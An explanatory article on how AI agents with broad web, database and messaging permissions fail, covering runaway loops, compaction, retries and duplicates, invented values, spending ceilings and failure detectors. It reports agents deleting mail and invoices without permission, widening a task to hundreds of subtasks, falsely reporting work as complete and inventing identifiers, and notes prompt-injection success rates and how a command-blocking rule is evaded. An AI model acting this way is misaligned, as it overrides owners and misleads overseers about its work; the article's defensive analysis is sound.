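# How AI agents with broad web, database and messaging permissions fail

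## What a tool-using agent is and what its permissions let it do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The model itself produces only text. The software, called the harness, turns some of that text into web searches, database changes, emails or commands on a computer. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to edit code and run tests. OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines, connects a model to their files, email and chat accounts.

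The damage an agent's mistake can do depends largely on its permissions, meaning what the surrounding software lets it do, whatever its written instructions say. An agent that can only read a folder may waste money or misreport what it found. If the same agent has an administrator's password and an email account, the same kind of mistake can delete records or reach every customer, even without an attacker. Researchers have spent more effort on attacks than on mistakes like these. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 security papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concerned what reaches the model, such as hostile text, and 4.7 per cent concerned the actions an agent takes through its tools.

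### The loop

A run begins when the harness assembles the context, which is the text the model can read at a given moment. The context holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software with the details filled in, such as a search with its query or an email with its recipient and wording. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where it repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call.

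Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent software. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only text, a sentence reporting the fix, so the loop ends.

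In the basic loop, the agent stops only when the model's output ends the run. A developer can add other stopping rules, such as a cap on turns or spending. A cap of two turns would have stopped the example before the edit. Anthropic considers running without a cap fine for a well-defined task, but says a request like "improve this codebase" can run long. The basic loop also doesn't check the model's closing message against the facts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of six OpenClaw agents, recorded several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete while the state of the system contradicted the report.

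### Compaction and memory files

Every result stays in the context, so the context grows with each tool call, and every model has a maximum context length. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls while answering one request and run out of space. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary. Anthropic warns developers that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request.

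Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described this happening to her in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. That worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting her mail. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction. This is her own diagnosis, and she acknowledged that she might have missed an instruction to "be proactive" when she removed all the ones she could find beforehand.

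Harnesses also let agents keep notes in files outside the context, so that plans and facts can outlast compaction or the session itself. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory at the start, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). But if an agent writes down something false, it will treat it as established when it reads the file later.

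### Teams and scheduled wake-ups

In that research system, a lead agent divides the question into parts and starts subagents, each of which works on one part in its own context. This lets the system run several searches at once and read far more than would fit in a single context. However, a subagent in Anthropic's agent software returns only its final response, so the lead agent receives a conclusion without the searches that led to it. In the research system, the lead agent also could not redirect its subagents while they ran. By Anthropic's figures from 2025, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many.

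A run can start without a message from a person. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways this happens in OpenClaw. A heartbeat wakes the agent at a fixed interval, every 30 minutes by default, with instructions to go through a checklist file and deal with anything that needs attention. A cron job starts the agent at a set time with a set task. OpenClaw's developers caution that an agent can itself create scheduled jobs, and that these keep running after the original conversation or task has ended.

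A hypothetical firm of twelve people sells ovens and refrigerators to restaurants. It runs a lead agent, five research subagents that search the web, an agent that edits the customer database, and an agent that sends email. The owner's standing request is to keep the customer list current and tell customers about anything that affects them. A scheduled job starts the lead agent at 2 a.m. every night. When this works well, a research subagent finds that a restaurant has moved, the database agent corrects the address, and the email agent asks the restaurant to confirm where its next delivery should go.

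All eight agents share one administrator credential. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system, and this one works for the database, the mail server and the firm's files. A research subagent that runs a command with it can therefore change a customer's record as easily as the database agent can, although nobody intended this.

### Reading, writing and sending

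The firm's agents do three kinds of thing, and a mistake in each has a different cost.

Reading does not change the firm's records. A mistaken search still costs money, because the firm pays for the model's tokens and often for the search. Reading can also expose data. Anything an agent reads enters its context and may appear in a later answer, and sending a web query that contains a customer's name discloses that name to the search company.

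Write access lets an agent change things that other people and programs rely on. If the database agent overwrites an address with a wrong one, the delivery driver and the next agent to look it up will both get the wrong address. The firm can often correct the error if somebody notices it and a good copy exists. Harnesses already handle reading and writing differently. Anthropic's, for example, runs read-only tools in parallel but runs tools that change things one at a time, so that they do not conflict.

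Permission to send messages lets an agent contact people outside the system. The firm can apologize for an email, but it can't take back what a customer has read, and the customer may already have acted on it.

Combining these permissions creates failures that none of them could produce alone. Suppose a research subagent confuses two restaurants with the same name and concludes that a customer has closed. If the agents can only read, the result is a wrong line in a report, which the owner may well catch. If they can also write, the database marks the customer as closed and the next delivery doesn't go out. The next night's agents then find the closure in the firm's own records, where it looks better supported than it did on a web page. If they can also send messages, the email agent writes to the restaurant about its closure, and the restaurant's confused reply becomes new text for the agents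 to act on. Leaking customer data also usually requires a combination of permissions, because an agent must be able to both read the private files and send information outside the firm.

Real permissions rarely divide this neatly, because many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command the computer accepts. Through a shell, an agent can read files, change them and contact other machines. Anthropic points out in its guide to permissions that if Claude Code has a shell, it can still download pages from other sites when its web-fetching tool is limited to approved ones. OpenClaw's developers say their assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if its owner connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across different conversations and chat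 services.

### Instructions and hard limits

The owner of the kitchen-equipment firm might add a line to the lead agent's instructions telling it never to email a customer without asking first. Most nights this would probably work. But the line is only text in the context, alongside the customer records and search results. The model may misjudge whether a reply to a customer counts as emailing one. Compaction may drop the line, as Yue believes happened to hers. The lead agent may also leave it out when it briefs the email agent.

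A hard limit is enforced by software outside the model, so the model cannot waive it. For example, the firm could set its mail server to reject any message from the email agent's account to an outside address. The agent might still try to send one, but the server would block it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, written instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules. OpenClaw's developers call guardrails in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) "soft guidance only".

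According to a lecture at UT Austin, an agent's owner must decide what the agent can touch and when it must ask. The first decision sets a boundary that holds even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. The second sets an approval step, where an action waits until a person allows it. An approval step can also be a hard limit if the harness holds the call back. Yue told the agent "don't action until I tell you to," but the harness did not enforce that instruction.

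Better models weaken the case for hard limits somewhat. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a later page of guidance, cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attempts at prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone plants text in a message, web page or file so that the agent will take it as an instruction. The attempts succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers now count the choice of model as a real safeguard, but they still recommend hard enforcement for anything whose consequences an owner would not accept "on a bad day". That seems right, since an agent that runs every night makes thousands of calls and even a rare lapse will turn up eventually. The contest is also only indirect evidence about agents that lose or misread their owner's instructions with no attacker present.

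Hard limits also have gaps. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push`, which publish code to a shared repository. The rule misses the same command written as `git -C . push`. Anthropic tells users that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox, which restricts file and network access however the command is worded. But Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex confines only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

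### Why owners grant wide access

Least privilege, a long-standing rule in security engineering, gives a program only the access its current task needs. OpenClaw's developers recommend much the same: "Start with the smallest access that still works", then widen it. Owners often have reasons for starting with broad access instead.

Broad access is easier to set up. The invented firm can set up one administrator credential in a few minutes, but for eight narrow ones it has to work out what each agent needs, then fix the owner's omissions as they cause errors. Getting an agent to work at all can be hard. Shapira and colleagues, who are AI researchers, found configuration "a messy, failure-prone process". Their agents often got stuck, and the researchers had to install parts of the browser and email tools by hand. OpenClaw's defaults also favour convenience. For a single trusted owner, it runs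 shell commands without approval prompts, which its developers describe as an intentional choice about the user's experience. Owners who follow the developers' advice to start small therefore have to change the default setting.

The work is also hard to predict. Anthropic's engineers built their research system around agents because nobody can plan the steps of open-ended research in advance. Each finding changes what to look for next. An owner who writes a narrow list of permissions has to guess those steps. The kitchen-equipment firm could not have known that checking one address would require a local planning register.

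Permission checks also interrupt the agent's work. When Anthropic's harness denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not go on. If an action needs approval at two in the morning, the request waits until somebody wakes up. During the day, the prompts arrive often enough that people stop reading them, which the UT Austin lecture calls prompt fatigue. The owner sees the interruptions but not the accidents they prevented, and so is tempted to widen the permissions until the interruptions stop.

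### The agents in "Agents of Chaos"

The setup Shapira and colleagues built in February 2026 is a well-documented real case of wide access. Six OpenClaw agents ran around the clock, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre) with 20 gigabytes of storage. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and the other two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents talked to people and to each other on Discord, a group-chat service, and had ProtonMail email accounts. They had unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on which tools they could use.

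They could also edit their own instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating rules, personality and notes about its user in plain text files, and inserts them into the context on every turn. An agent that can edit those files can change its own rules, and a person can persuade it to do so. Long-term memory is stored in similar files. Shortly before compaction, the harness prompts the agent to save anything important, but Shapira and colleagues found that memory carried over between sessions fairly unreliably.

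Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to trick or break the agents and also made ordinary requests of them. The study distinguishes an agent's owner, who configures it and can change or revoke its permissions, from non-owners, meaning anyone else who can send it text. Both could reach the agents through Discord and email, against the advice of OpenClaw's developers, who intend each installation for one trusted user or group and warn that everyone who can message an agent can steer the same set of permissions. The agents did have less access than a typical home user's would, because OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there, while these machines held only what the researchers put on them.

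The agents were less independent than their permissions allowed. People started most of their actions, and scheduled jobs often failed to run until a software update on 10 February. Even after the update, the agents rarely set up autonomous work unless somebody told them to. The study is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what they do when left alone. Its eleven main cases come from researchers who were looking for failures, and include an agent that disabled its own email to protect a stranger's secret. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen in a realistic setting, not to estimate how often they happen. One example of each failure is enough for that purpose.

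## Searches and conversations that do not stop

A runaway loop is agent activity that keeps repeating after it has stopped serving the task. Without a cap on turns or spending, the agent continues until the model ends the run. If the agent has read-only permissions, the loop mostly wastes money, but an agent that can write records or send messages will repeat those actions too. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a review of real incidents, includes runaway loops in a group of 30 cases where an agent put a service or machine out of action.

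An agent may run for a long time because its task is long. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over the first half of 2026. Those users expect the agent to work for a long while. Anyone who wants to stop runaway loops therefore has to tell useless repetition from slow work, and the two can look alike from outside. Useless repetition can start in at least four ways.

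### Searching for something that does not exist

Suppose the owner of the kitchen-equipment firm thinks a restaurant has moved and asks for its new address, but the restaurant has closed. A research subagent searches for the restaurant's name, finds no new address, rewords the query and searches again. A badly worded query can also return nothing, so no single empty result shows that there is no address to find, and the subagent always has some reason to try again. The loop ends if the subagent gives up or, worse, settles on a wrong address. It would be better to write a stopping rule into the task, such as reporting that no new address was found if neither the business register nor the restaurant's website gives one.

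In June 2025, Anthropic reported that early versions of the research system described earlier started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. Its engineers then ran simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools, and watched the agents work step by step. They saw agents continue when they already had enough results, and write long, specific queries that returned very little. An agent that searches the public web for something that exists only in a company's Slack messages will also fail, however many queries it tries.

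The finished system still used about fifteen times the tokens of a chat, but the extra tokens improved its results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. It is therefore hard to decide when an agent should stop, since agents that search more tend to find more.

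Anthropic's main remedy was to change the prompts. The new ones told the lead agent how much effort each kind of question deserved:

- for a simple fact, one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls
- for a direct comparison, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each
- for complex research, possibly more than ten subagents with clearly divided work

The lead agent also had to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task. Before this change, when the brief was only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers also told agents to start with short, broad queries and narrow them later.

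Anthropic says the effort rules helped prevent excessive effort on simple queries, but it doesn't report how many runaway searches occurred before and after the rules were added. The rules are also written instructions, so their effect depends on how well the model identifies simple questions.

The account is now partly out of date. It describes models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well judge better when to stop. Running several agents at once has also become fairly common. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users managed three or more at the same time at some point each week. But incidents from 2026 show that the problem continued after those early versions.

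### Retrying a tool that keeps failing

One of those incidents comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) retells it on his company's blog in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services provider gave an agent direct read and write access to its internal billing databases so that it could reconcile anomalies in the accounting ledger. The agent reached a record in which a null, the marker a database uses for a missing value, was corrupted. It called a formatting tool to handle the record, and the tool failed.

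Without any attacker involved, an agent repeatedly tried and failed to correct a record, and each attempt triggered more paid calls to outside software. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same sum.

Those figures imply more than four calls a second, at an average of roughly $3.30 each. That is very fast for an agent that waits for each result before choosing its next action, so some of the calls probably ran in parallel. It is also much too fast for a person to notice the trouble and step in.

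A second attempt is often sensible, because a busy server may refuse one request and accept the next, and the error message may not show whether the fault is temporary. But a damaged record will usually fail in the same way every time. A limit on attempts, with a procedure for handling the failure, would have ended the loop. After three failures, for instance, the agent could set the record aside, continue with the rest of the ledger and report the one it could not fix. Churchill similarly argues that an agent should stop and hand over any error it cannot resolve.

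The model may not break out of the loop by itself. Language models continue the text already in their context, so a context full of similar attempts can make another one more likely. Shapira and colleagues cite research on these self-reinforcing loops, which newer models have often, but not always, overcome. Some of that research traces looping in reasoning models to a tendency to avoid the correct action when it is harder. In the ledger case, the harder action may have been to admit that a person needed to look at the record.

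### Agents that answer each other

Two agents can keep a conversation going because each one's reply enters the other's context as a new request. If the kitchen-equipment firm's email agent writes to a supplier that also uses an email agent, the two could keep thanking each other and offering further help. People end such exchanges by not replying. An agent that runs each time a message arrives needs a way to do the same, or a cap on the number of replies.

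OpenClaw has something like this for scheduled wake-ups, where an agent that finds nothing to do returns a fixed phrase that the harness discards. The setup that Shapira and colleagues studied had no equivalent for ordinary messages. Ash, one of their agents, announced over a dozen times in a single episode that it was done responding, then answered whoever addressed it next.

In the same study, researchers deliberately tried to start endless loops after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. The researchers later discovered that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making the agents write more. A non-owner then made four attempts to start a real loop over Discord.

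The non-owner first asked Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until it found none. Ash found one altered file, kept checking at increasing intervals for about three minutes, then declared the files stable and stopped.

The non-owner then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file, so that each check would create a new change. Ash wrote two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a stopping condition. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill, but it left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

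In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux began to mistake its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and publicly posted its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash identified the confusion precisely but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

Finally, the non-owner told Ash and Flux to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages, which the next section discusses.

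Two of the four attempts ended on their own, and the requests for the other two set no end point. Ash and Flux were following the relay instruction correctly when they replied to each other on the ninth day. The experiment is good evidence that agents will accept an endless task without asking when it should finish, but weaker evidence that they fall into loops unprompted. Shapira and colleagues conclude that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing. That seems too strong for the first attempt, which lasted three minutes and stopped for a sensible reason.

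The loop also used only 60,000 tokens over nine days, or under 7,000 a day. The total is less than a third of what fits in one context window of Anthropic's research system. A loop this slow would add little to a bill, which may let it run longer.

### Subagents that start more subagents

Delegation can repeat if the harness lets subagents start subagents of their own. A subagent that finds its part of a question too large can divide it again, as the lead agent divided the whole. The total can become excessive even though each agent starts only a handful of helpers, and the excess is visible only to someone who counts the agents across the whole tree.

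Tool calls multiply quickly when subagents can start their own subagents. If each agent starts five, three levels below the lead agent contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. At 30 tool calls each, they make 4,650 calls, compared with 150 if there were only one level. A fourth level would add 625 subagents and bring the total to 23,400 calls. Most of the work also happens far from the original request, because 125 of the 155 subagents are at the bottom level, where each works from a summary of a summary of what the owner asked for.

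*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), an unconfirmed report from a small news site, describes a Codex agent running on an early test version of a model. On 10 July 2026, the agent received a single prompt to validate a user interface. It started 826 child tasks and used an estimated $78,000 of tokens, or about $94 per task, with no spending cap and no alerts. The work spread from the interface to server infrastructure, the login system, auditing and release preparation. If the account is accurate, the agent interpreted its job more broadly as it started more tasks, and each new area led it to start still more.

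A tree of this kind stops growing when the harness blocks another level or when the whole tree uses up its shared allowance.

### The cost of rereading

Loops cost more than the number of steps suggests, because the model rereads the whole context at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 200,000 at the two-hundredth. The total is

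1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 20,100,000 tokens.

The agent has gathered only 200,000 tokens of text but has read 20.1 million. If it had stopped after 100 steps, half as many, it would have read 5.05 million, about a quarter of that total. The later steps of a loop therefore use the most tokens, so stopping early reduces token use by a larger proportion than it reduces the number of steps.

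The bill usually rises more slowly than this, because model providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. Splitting the work among subagents also reduces rereading, since each starts with a short context. At the same 1,000 tokens a step, a subagent that takes 30 steps reads 465,000 tokens, and the 155 subagents together read about 72 million. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, helps too, but the agent may repeat failed searches if the summary leaves them out.

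Waiting can use many tokens for the same reason. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a goal mode in Codex that restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each turn. An agent waiting for a slow job keeps checking whether it has finished, and at each check the model rereads a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. These figures come from one small software firm, and the goal-mode sessions may also have had the biggest tasks. A tool that lets the agent sleep until the job is done would prevent the repeated checks.

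### Ceilings on calls and spending

The simplest stopping rule is a ceiling on the number of calls an agent makes or their total cost. The harness keeps a running total and refuses any call that would exceed the limit. Churchill insists that this check come before each paid action. A spending dashboard or an alert only reports money already spent. At the accounting agent's rate of over $800 a minute, the agent would have spent more than $8,000 before an alert reached somebody ten minutes later. A ceiling of 200 calls would have held the cost to roughly $670.

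Owners should also check whether their provider's spending limit actually stops charges. Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware, reported on a Google Cloud customer who had a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap and still received an $18,000 bill. The charges came from an attacker using an exposed key, not from an agent loop, but the cap would not have stopped a runaway agent either.

A limit on calls and a limit on spending catch different mistakes. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), another report from the same news site, describes an agent that rented five large servers from Amazon for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, though Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. Renting servers takes only a few calls, so a call limit would probably have missed this. A spending limit would have caught it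 only if it included the cost of running the servers as well as the model's tokens.

A spending ceiling can stop useful work as well as runaway work. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026), OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 of tokens a day. A daily ceiling of $5,000 would interrupt them about once a day. The accounting agent spent about seven times their daily amount in under an hour, so an hourly ceiling would separate the two cases much better than a daily one.

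Normal use also changes. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates how fast OpenAI researchers' use of agents is growing, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At that pace, a ceiling set at twice today's use would begin to block ordinary work in about a month. The owner would then have to keep raising it, and could easily raise it too far. The kitchen-equipment firm has an easier problem because its agents do much the same work every night. It can set a tight ceiling and investigate whenever use reaches it.

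The ceiling can also stop the agent partway through a change. If the database agent stops while updating a customer's address, the record may combine a new street with an old postcode. The harness should let the agent finish or undo that update before stopping it, and should return whatever the agent has found so far. Otherwise the next run may start from nothing and hit the same ceiling.

### Detecting repeated calls

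The harness can also look for repetition directly. It can compare each call with recent ones and stop the agent after the same request to the same tool has returned the same error several times. This check takes almost no computation and would catch many loops caused by a failing tool. It would miss an agent that rewords its query each time, and it would have missed Ash and Flux, who wrote something new in every message. Some identical calls are also useful, such as checking every few minutes whether a long test has finished.

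Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a more flexible detector. It records what the agent writes at each step, how uncertain the model was, which tool it used, how long the call took and whether it failed. Training on healthy runs alone teaches the detector to predict the next step. It keeps a running total of the agent's deviations from those predictions, so many small deviations can together trigger an alarm. Scoring each step takes about 200 microseconds and requires no extra call to a language model.

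Dubey tested the detector on live agents with real tools, deliberately causing failures in some runs. It caught between 48 and 100 per cent of the loops, depending on the collection of runs. But its accuracy depended heavily on the model whose runs it was trained on. When Dubey trained it on runs by one small model and applied it to another doing the same task, it flagged 75 per cent of the healthy runs. Retraining it on the second model's runs restored most of its accuracy. An owner who switches models without retraining the detector could lose most of the agent's good work to false alarms.

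A false alarm does less harm if the harness can resume the run. In Dubey's tests, restarting a flagged run from the last step where it gathered facts rescued 45 per cent of failures, compared with 16 per cent for sampling another attempt. These figures cover several kinds of failure, including loops.

Dubey also tested a check closer to what the accounting agent needed, which compared each tool result with the forms that the tool could legitimately return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46 per cent of the cases where Dubey had corrupted the agent's context, nearly always within one step. In a ledger, a check like this could set a damaged record aside before the agent tried to repair it, if somebody had specified what a valid record looks like.

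### Tests of progress

A progress test measures whether the task is any nearer to completion. The harness tracks a count, such as unreconciled ledger records or failing software tests, and stops the agent if the count hasn't changed after a set number of steps. The accounting agent would have failed such a test almost immediately. For a search, the harness might stop the agent after ten queries that find no relevant new source.

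Progress is harder to measure in research than in a ledger. Anthropic's engineers observe that one agent may search three sources and another ten, and both may be working correctly. A difficult search can go a long time before a query returns anything useful. A strict test of progress would stop the agent just before that query, while a looser test would let hopeless searches run longer.

A harness can also count the wrong thing. Ash and Flux produced a protocol and a set of reusable instructions during their nine days, so a count of finished documents would have shown steady progress on work nobody had requested. The harness cannot rely on the agent's own reports either, because the agents in that study often said they had finished tasks when they had not. The measure has to be based on the owner's request and on something outside the conversation, but when the request is open-ended, the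 owner may not know what to measure.

### Limits on depth

The most direct way to stop a tree of agents from growing is to forbid subagents from starting their own. In the earlier example, that rule cuts 155 subagents to five. But it doesn't limit how many the lead agent starts, and the 50 subagents in Anthropic's early system could all have been on one level. An owner also needs to cap the total number of subagents or set a single allowance of calls for the whole tree. A shared allowance of 300 calls limits the total however the agents divide the work, although one wasteful subagent may use up calls the others needed.

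Forbidding subagents to divide their work further does the most harm when a task turns out to be larger than it looked. Anthropic's system found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by splitting the job among subagents, while a single agent searching one company after another failed. A subagent that finds a job of that size inside its own part, and may not split it, has to work through it slowly or return it unfinished. Returning it is usually better, because the lead agent can see the whole task and divide the work again. In Anthropic's 2025 design, though, the lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch before it continued, so a task returned early could still be held up until the slowest subagent finished.

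## Records, accounts and scheduled jobs nobody asked for

An agent with write access leaves behind records and scheduled jobs that can keep doing harm after it stops, unlike a loop that only reads. During its nightly run, the kitchen-equipment firm's agent might enter the same restaurant twice, make up a telephone number for it, or schedule a daily check of its opening hours that is still running two years later.

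People usually notice such additions later than deletions. When a record disappears, the next person who needs it notices that it's missing. An extra record causes no error, so nobody looks for it, and the mistake tends to surface only when someone acts on it, for instance when the restaurant receives two invoices. Kacee Johnson, who directs the AI Native Accounting Foundation, described a similar delay in Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*. She has seen customer-support agents mark tickets as resolved when the problem remained, and nobody found out until the customer came back.

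### Duplicates from retries

Suppose the database agent adds a customer. The database saves the record, but its confirmation is lost, and the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent sends the request again, the database creates a second record.

Let q be the probability that a confirmation goes missing, and suppose the agent retries until one arrives. It makes a first retry with probability q, a second with probability q², and so on, and every retry adds a duplicate. The expected number of duplicates per intended record is

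q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q).

At q = 0.02 this is about 0.0204, so 50,000 writes leave about 1,020 duplicates. First retries account for 1,000 of them and second retries for 20, so a limit of three attempts would hardly change the total, though it would have ended the accounting agent's loop.

The formula assumes that the agent never checks whether the first attempt worked, but current models usually do. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated billing, email, ticketing and other services, made some requests fail on purpose, and recorded every action that took effect. When a write had gone through but the agent saw only a timeout, the six strongest models looked for the record before trying again, so they created a duplicate in only 0.5 per cent of runs. Two weaker models created one in 18 per cent. The instructions asked for every action to happen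 exactly once, and without that sentence the weaker models created considerably more duplicates.

The formula still applies to software that retries without the model's knowledge. Many client libraries, which send requests on a program's behalf, automatically resend requests that time out. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent.

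Checking also fails when the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no record, sends the request again, and both arrive. The six strongest models created duplicates in 56 per cent of these runs. At Li's rates, the example's 1,000 writes with a missing first confirmation would leave about 5 duplicates if all had already landed and about 560 if all were still on the way.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. A request that will never arrive and one that will arrive late look identical until the late one arrives. An agent that eventually resends lost requests will therefore also resend late ones, creating a duplicate if the delay is longer than its wait. In tests with delays of 40 seconds to two hours, holding each retry for an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16 per cent of runs, and the average run took about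 50 minutes.

When a write had gone wrong in this way, the agents created duplicates in 28 per cent of runs where an up-to-date lookup existed, but in only 13 per cent of runs where they had no way to look up a record, because there they usually asked a human operator instead. In 90 per cent of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an owner can't count on hearing about it.

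### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request, used so that repeated copies count only once. The harness creates a key for "add this restaurant" before the first attempt, and the database stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the database returns the stored result and adds nothing. In the earlier example, the agent would still send about 51,020 requests, but the database would hold 50,000 records. The key also solves the problem of late requests, because the second copy to arrive has no effect.

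When Li let every service accept keys and changed nothing else, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the end.

Having the harness attach the keys is safer than letting the model choose them. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models the correct key alongside an invalid one. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the smaller OpenAI models, retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 trials. When the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the wrong one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two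 other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to calculate a request's key from the details of the operation, so that a retry automatically produces the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time, rounded to a fixed interval. Including the rounded time lets a firm place the same order again next week without the supplier's system treating it as a retry. But a retry just after the interval ends gets a new key, and two genuine, identical orders within one interval count as one.

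Services also discard old keys. Liu and colleagues assume that a service keeps each key for 24 hours. If the firm's agent misses a confirmation at 2:05 on Tuesday morning and retries at 2:10 the next morning, such a service would treat the retry as a new request.

Removing duplicates afterwards is harder than preventing them, because two matching records may both be genuine. Ellen Choi, who runs an accounting consultancy, told Accounting Today that her agent mistook a client's legitimate purchases for duplicate payments and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. The agent had read-only access, so no refund went out. Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting-software company Sage, gave an experimental agent write access to a fictional company's books. When two invoices arrived from the same vendor for the same amount on the same day, the agent deleted one without asking.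 It could not tell from the name, amount and date whether the invoice was a duplicate, so it should have asked the vendor or Harris.

### Invented values

Many systems won't save a record with an empty field. An agent that doesn't know a restaurant's telephone number can report the gap or make up a number, but the system will save the record only if the agent makes one up.

Models differ greatly in how often they fill in tool fields that a task doesn't need. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave models a tool with twenty fields, of which the task needed three. Some of the others were for values the model could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results, which only the service can supply. Two models filled in such a field in all of their 125 calls, while five others never did in 72. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see. Showing the models only the three relevant fields ended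 the problem. An owner can often prevent this by making fields optional or hiding them from the agent.

Some tool fields can't be removed, such as the one that identifies a customer or machine. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory-analytics agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. Across 72 tool calls, the model made up 43 per cent of the identifiers. In one case, a query for an invented identifier returned no rows, and the agent reported that a workstation had no recorded faults. If the tool had accepted only identifiers already in the factory's database, it would have rejected the call.

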